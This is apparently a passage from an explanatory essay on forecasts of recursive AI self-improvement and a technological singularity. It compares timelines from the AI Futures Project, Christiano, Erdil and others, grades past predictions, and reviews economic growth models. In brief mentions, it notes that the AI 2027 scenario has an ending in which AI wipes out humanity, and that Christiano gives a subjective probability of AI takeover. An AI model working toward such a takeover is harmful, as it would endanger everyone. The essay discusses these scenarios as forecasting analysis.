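| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
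| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal, with no probability) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, combined | December 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 50% by 2030 |
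| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Software intelligence explosion | 10 to 20% within three years |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| David Thorstad | 2024 | Growth that accelerates until AI is far beyond people | No date, and doubts that it will happen |

OpenAI's date is a goal, not a forecast. Sam Altman announced it together with the goal of a "research intern" by September 2026. A company can set a goal to focus its staff or impress investors without thinking success is likely. It also usually decides for itself whether it has succeeded, as OpenAI did when it declared the research intern finished on time.

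The forecasts also concern different events. Automating AI research is a much narrower achievement than automating all work, so the AI Futures Project's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 can't be compared directly. Their forecasts are closer when they answer the same question. Patel asked whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and reports that Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50 percent.

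### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project simulates a leading AI company from the present until its systems are far beyond people. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the main milestones:

1. **Automated coder.** The company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
2. **Superhuman AI researcher.** The company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI.
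3. **Superintelligent AI researcher.** The AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the company's median researcher.
4. **Top-expert-dominating AI.** The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. **Artificial superintelligence.** At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

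The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which does more of the coding and chooses better experiments, so efficiency rises faster. The forecast date also depends on how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Nobody knows this, so the forecasters estimate it in three ways.

**Time horizons.** The original method extends METR's trend in time horizons to the task length at which programmers would no longer be needed. That length is a guess. Kokotajlo first chose tasks that take a person three years and that the AI completes 80 percent of the time, then later reduced the three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The forecasters also disagree about how much the doubling time will shrink, and are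 unsure whether any finite task length is the right threshold.

**Coding uplift.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate the uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the remainder would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one of these numbers affects the result.

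| Inputs | Months needed from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Remainder doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The date depends much less on the threshold than on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. The 1.2 figure is the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers in early 2026, and METR thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey in April. The two figures give dates 20 months apart.

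**Revenue.** AI companies' revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an automated coder, and that figure is another guess. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company sells instead of keeping for research.

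All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all rely on the same projection of effective compute. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

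Once AI has automated coding, *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them, matters more in the model. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of chips for experiments. In the fastest simulations, research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress keeps accelerating. The same balance determines whether r is above 1, except that here the AI researchers get better instead of more numerous. In other simulations, the acceleration dies out, and superintelligence is delayed until the company has more chips. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60 percent chance within three years.

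### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

The group became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own coding and then reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. In one ending, the AI wipes out humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the project, but 2027 was still his most likely single year. The median can be later than the most likely year because the event could come much later than that year but not much earlier.

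The forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again:

| Update | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates from coding uplift and revenue |

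The December revision moved the model's date for fully automated coding three to five years later. Most of the change came from correcting the model, which had assumed that AI would speed up research a great deal before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo also said that progress was somewhat slower than in the story. Newspapers treated the revision as a retreat, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline".

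Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They adopted METR's enlarged test, added results for new models and shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. New data explain only part of the change, because Kokotajlo also reduced the required task length from three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

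Even in August, the forecasts were very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by October 2070. He had moved his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data.

The November update brought the largest change, which was to the forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. By November, all the authors expected it in 2027.

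### What the November update rests on

Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. METR's estimates imply that AI was speeding Anthropic up by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Such a speedup would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the same group had estimated in August that events were moving at only 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace.

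The authors then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra index point to software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
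| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that a software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures model and keep only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date but is the least convincing. When almost every simulation fails to predict the present, the few that succeed may have the right inputs, or the model may be wrong in a way that no inputs can fix. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller effect of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

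The other methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on information from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The figure of 1.7 is also fragile. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's total speed-up is only 1.3. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, as METR estimates, AI would make the company only about 1.2 times as fast, which is the level the forecasters assume for May in their own check. The case for such a sudden revision would then be much weaker.

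Models that start from other evidence gave somewhat later dates at the end of 2025. Some still use the human brain to estimate how much computing is needed, as Kurzweil did for 2045, but they also simulate how AI would speed up research. The original version of Davidson's model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. With newer data on computing and algorithms, its median date falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's model, GATE, gives 2034.

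### Forecasts from judgement

Clark reached his figure of over 60 percent by weighing many public benchmarks. On a test of reproducing published research, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On an Anthropic test of making a small training program run faster, the average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. AI agents still did only about half as well as human researchers when asked to train small models further.

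Clark doubts that AI can yet produce radically new ideas, but argues that it may not need to. He thinks most progress comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could build its own successor with fairly ordinary engineering, though more slowly than if it were inventive. This is a plausible case for automation but a weaker one for an intelligence explosion, which full automation does not guarantee. Clark also relies heavily on benchmarks, where agents do much better than they do on real work, according to the companies' records.

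Christiano's forecast has changed far more. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano*, he gave 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Now he sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. His two main reasons, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), are the METR report and AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science. He also admits that progress has been much faster than he had predicted.

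BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, which resembles mathematics and attracts more investment. The comparison shows how suddenly a field can change. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas a new training method may need a large experiment, and Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing. In the lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he also warned that any probability given for an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of similar past cases can supply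 one.

Patel forecasts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). He thinks today's models are worse than people at almost everything, but that AI research offers unusually many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers the objection that choosing the right measure is the hard part. Like Forethought, he points out that methods developed for one narrow task have often worked elsewhere. He therefore expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

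Erdil accepts that better AI would speed up research, but thinks the evidence is too weak to make an explosion likely without more chips or data. Such an explosion would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before fading, and nobody has observed this. He still expects rapid progress, and thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

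Mowshowitz thinks many people overreacted to the METR report, partly because they had ignored earlier evidence. Still, unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher appeared by the end of 2028. In *AI #194*, he advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

### What AI researchers say

The best-known survey is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about full automation in two ways:

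- When will machines, without help, be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people? The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047.
- When will it be possible to build machines that do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people? The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The answers also changed greatly when researchers gave the probability of an event by a given year instead of the year in which it would reach a given probability, as the AI Futures Project notes. Most of the researchers had probably not thought much about forecasting, so neither date deserves much weight. The change over time is more informative. A year earlier, the answers to the same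 two questions were 2060 and 2164.

The survey also asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly right. The argument is that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A slim majority put the chance at about even or better. Respondents answered before reasoning models and useful coding agents existed.

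In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

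Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher thought METR's chart could be used to estimate when automated research would arrive, since agents might need only about five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

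Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know more. They also have a financial interest in success, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism, and one said that raising the subject could make a researcher look like "a bit of a crackpot". The sample can't show who is right, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement.

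### What if companies slow down?

Most of the early dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Christiano's one in three applies only "if we do not slow", and the AI Futures Project makes the same assumption. The group admitted in August that it had not always been clear about this, and that its members had sometimes made different assumptions. Its dates are now for what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible, so they should be earlier than its members' best guesses about what will happen.

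Anthropic has already begun some deliberate delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

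Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's models:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 37 days for superintelligence |
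| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week postponement has so little effect because research continues in the meantime, and the training run can use whatever researchers discover while waiting. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. A waiting period matters more because it applies to every new model, though researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

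These estimates depend on the same models that failed to predict the acceleration METR found, so the exact numbers of days mean little. The difference between one late training run and a repeated wait is easier to trust, because it follows from how the research works. None of the measures comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. Outsiders would also find it hard to check that any delay has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date and the new one, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

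## How have dated predictions fared?

Forecasters have been predicting dates for the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. The early dates passed without it, and von Foerster's doomsday prediction also failed. More recently, AI has often reached particular results sooner than forecasters expected.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50 percent chance. Some required interpretation, since a 1980 prediction that AI would come "within thirty years" could be recorded as 2010 or as 1995, the middle of the range.

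The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, in 34 of the 95 predictions (36 percent). Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation, which is that a date about twenty years off makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them before the end of their career. If forecasters had been tracking a real date, the predicted wait should have shrunk over the decades, yet the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 show much the same pattern as the others. The evidence for a habit of predicting about twenty years ahead is fairly weak, though, since almost two thirds of the predictions fall outside the 16-to-25-year range.

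The study is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding was a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered and both authors accept. They had divided the predictions using a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and Good, among others, were in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

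| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because those who think it is far off choose other work. We can't infer from this which group was more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala had a good reason to doubt all the groups that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts the first human-level AI gets no such feedback.

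### Do people date the singularity to save themselves?

According to the Maes–Garreau law, people expect the singularity to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Of these, 12 (22 percent) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so if the dates had been scattered evenly over the sixty years around the expected death. This gives little support to the idea that forecasters tend to predict AI near the end of their own lives.

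A looser version of the law says only that people choose a date within their own lifetime. This is hard to test, because a forty-year-old who says "twenty years" out of habit fits it even if fear of death plays no part. If the law were true, we would have reason to distrust the forecasters' judgement, but we would still have to examine their arguments.

### How the wording changes the grade

Armstrong and Sotala cite Kurzweil's prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" as a claim already in checkable form. But whether it is graded as correct depends on which version of the test is used. A program might fool a third of casual judges for five minutes, years before any program could withstand several hours of questioning by experts, and either result would fit Kurzweil's wording. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later used Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*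 as one of five case studies, and concluded from them that experts are generally overconfident.

Partly correct predictions cause a similar problem, because the success rate depends on how they are counted. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field, makes predictions that readers can check within about a year. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses among the ten from 2025. The success rate is 20 percent if only full hits count, 45 percent if a partial hit counts as half, and 70 percent if it counts in full. The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

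### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project put many numbers in *AI 2027* so that people could check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction for 2025 a pace score. A score of 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if the fictional company took six months to reach some level and real companies took nine, the score would be about 0.67.

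In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 percent. A note added in July raised this to about 75 percent as more data came in. These are some of the individual results:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
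| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* attributes the difference to compute, which grew mostly on schedule and was the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave compute less weight because they are less sure what a given amount of compute can achieve than how much compute there will be. Their choice is sensible, and it lowers the overall figure by 10 to 20 points.

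The grade for time horizons depends on which of the project's own curves we use. METR's time horizons at 80 percent success grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the graph published with the story, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the model behind the graph.

Research uplift scored far lower than the other measures. The group wrote the story before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It later lowered its estimate of the uplift at the start of 2025, and its new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one member explained that they had mostly changed their minds about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was rising. In another comment, the AI Futures Project said that the grade was arguably too harsh.

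Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to adjust their dates. In the story, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the pace of 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

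This calculation assumes that reality lags behind the story by the same proportion throughout. But the 2025 predictions cover a period when AI was doing little of the research, so they are a poor test of the feedback loop that drives the rest of the story. In August the group dropped the oldest predictions from its grading and still found reality somewhat behind the story, yet by November it judged that AI's contribution to progress was ahead of the story. A single multiplier cannot describe progress when benchmark scores lag behind the story and the feedback runs ahead of it.

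The grade also leaves out events that are hard to quantify. Most of those predicted for 2025 happened roughly on time, but according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the story's account of mid-2026 did worse. The story predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which seems not to have happened. Of the numerical predictions checked in that update, the one about public concern was furthest off. A survey showed that concern had not grown as the story predicted.

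Events have run somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario, as most of its authors expected. When it was published, Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found events only about a month behind.

### Forecasts that were too slow

At the turn of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey that asked them to predict AI results for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with what happened:

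| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
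| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI's performance well on mathematics and research tasks, but overestimated it in software repair and underestimated it in hacking. Their largest error on financial questions was underestimating revenue by nearly half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Many of them assumed revenue would at most triple, which would have produced $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

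Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even so, they gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

The most influential long-range forecast of the early 2020s was probably much too late. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report used comparisons with the brain and other guesses to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and then when a company could afford it. Her dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges this about twenty years too late, though her forecasts of spending and chip prices were good. Her main error was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30 percent a year, when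 it was improving by about 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent a year gives a gain of less than fourfold, while 200 percent gives 243-fold.

Cotra had taken the low figure mainly from a study of progress on an image-recognition task where researchers had already made the easy gains, and she had said she trusted this input least. It is too early in 2026 to call a forecast for the 2050s wrong, but one of its main inputs has proved wrong. The case also qualifies the advice from Armstrong and his co-authors to trust models over expert judgement, because someone still has to judge what goes into the model.

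Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made a similar mistake. He had expected AI systems' time horizons on large, easily checked programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the ratio at around 20 and thought well over 100 was plausible.

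His forecast that progress would be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026 is less clearly too low, since METR's range for Anthropic starts at 1.3. In April, he estimated in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* that AI made engineering at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Lifland's November revision moved his median by about three years in under three months. Either he had been reacting too slowly, as Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* suggests many forecasters do, or he was now reacting too strongly. Both are reasons to give less weight to the exact year.

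### What follows from a poor record

Until human-level AI arrives, the only error a forecast of its date can be shown to have made is being too early, so the failure of past forecasts doesn't establish that today's are too early as well. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2040, and that in 2000 forecasters spread their guesses evenly between 2000 and 2080. Their average guess is exactly right. By the end of 2026, about a third of the dates have passed, and all of those were too early. The guesses that are too late can't be shown wrong until 2040, so an observer in 2026 would see only overoptimistic errors, even though the group as a whole is unbiased.

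Each year that passes without the predicted AI rules out some of the forecast dates. Someone who thought in 2020 that AI was equally likely to arrive at any point in the next twenty years had a median date of 2030. By the start of 2026, with no such AI, that median had moved to 2033. The shift would be the same even if the forecaster had an excellent record.

Armstrong and Sotala conclude that anyone predicting when AI will arrive should be much less certain, and the later underestimates support this too. Extra uncertainty would mostly add later dates to a forecast centred on late 2027, which has hardly any room for earlier ones, but it could also add decades of earlier dates to a forecast centred on the 2050s. The past habit of predicting AI in "twenty years" also doesn't count against people who now predict one or two, because they are making a different kind of forecast that will soon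 be tested.

### Predictions that can fail soon

Short-range forecasts give experts the quick feedback they need, but success at them may not carry over to longer-range forecasts. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. People with such different expectations can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI says this disagreement about meaning is a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who expects full automation much later. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore does little to show which of them is right.

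Some one-year predictions also cannot be graded. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to persuade people, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

The biggest claims are the hardest to check. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay series that predicted AI able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 and an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. It marks the first prediction as open, since 18 months remained, and the second as pending. A good score on the series' other predictions would be evidence about chips and test results, but only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion.

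The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is harder to check than Erdil's forecasts about video games and laundry-folding robots. It depends on whether a company would prefer AI researchers to human ones, and no company is likely to test this by dismissing its human researchers. Anyone will be able to see at the end of 2027 whether Erdil's forecasts have come true.

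## Would faster AI research speed up everything else?

A singularity of the kind Ulam and Kurzweil described needs technology in general to speed up, not only AI. Faster AI research would bring that about only if AI systems that are good at improving AI also became good at chemistry, medicine and engineering. More thinking would then have to produce more discoveries in those fields, and somebody would have to turn the discoveries into things that people use. Even if AI's gains spread to other fields, many economists doubt that the economy would accelerate nearly as much as AI.

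### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to bring a hundred years of technical progress within a decade. If the century after 1925 had gone at that speed, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929.

Their argument is about the growth of research effort, which they measure by how many human researchers it would take to do the same thinking:

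1. Each year, better software lets the same chips run about 10 times as many AI systems of a given ability, and the stock of chips for running them grows about 2.5-fold. AI research effort therefore grows about 25-fold a year.
2. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year.
3. Once AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers, total effort grows at close to the AI rate.
4. A century of progress in a decade requires total effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or a little less than one doubling a year.
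5. Even if AI research effort grew only 5-fold a year, it would grow about 10-million-fold in a decade.

A rough check supports the figure of 600. Human research effort growing at 4 percent a year would increase about 50-fold in an ordinary century. Doing the same work ten times as fast would take at least ten times as many researchers, for a total increase of at least about 500-fold.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for these by raising the requirement tenfold, to about 10,000 times today's effort, which is still far below 10 million. But the tenfold figure is a guess, and a multiplier may be the wrong kind of adjustment, because if thinking and experiments are complements, no amount of thinking can replace missing experiments. The formula for compute bottlenecks can illustrate this if laboratories take the place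 of chips. At a σ of 0.71, research could never go more than about six times as fast on the same equipment, so a century of progress would take almost 18 years however many AI researchers there were. At 0.83, a thousandfold increase in research labour would be enough for a tenfold speed-up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers would reuse old data, run simulations and design much better experiments. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. That is true if we are counting discoveries, but it is much less clear that such uneven progress would transform an economy, which also needs food, buildings and hospitals.

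Their model also assumes that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this, as Ho and Whitfill did, but still treats a technological explosion as probable.

### When output buys more chips

AI can also affect the rest of the economy through investment. Better AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips, and more chips lead to better AI. The concept of a software intelligence explosion does not include this loop.

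Adding the economic loop can push a process that would otherwise fade over the threshold. In the earlier example with λ at 0.35, the two software loops added up to 0.85. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms also raises spending on chips by 0.4 percent, and that 1 percent more chips speeds up research by 0.5 percent. The economic loop then adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which brings the total to 1.05, so progress accelerates.

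Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled this loop and how research in one sector helps research in others. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, they automated all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth reached infinity within six years.

Surprisingly little automation elsewhere is enough. However, chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the economic feedback loop is much slower than the software one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to remove this delay eventually by building factories that make more robots, but in 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, though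 many growth economists doubt that it will.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most models of a software intelligence explosion, is also the leading sceptic about how much such an explosion would affect the economy. In 2019 he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones published a model of AI as a further stage of automation. In this model, as summarised in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), tasks that resist automation can hold back growth, but growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both making goods and finding ideas.

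Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at part of the economy's work and nothing else changed:

output multiplies by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the work's share of the economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which means tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Output at σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
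|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All work that people do at a computer (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The gains are small because unlimited software doesn't cook a meal or rewire a house. Computers fit this pattern. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they are everywhere, but their share of the economy's income has stayed at a few percent because their prices fell so fast. The table leaves out new inventions, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of the change to come from those.

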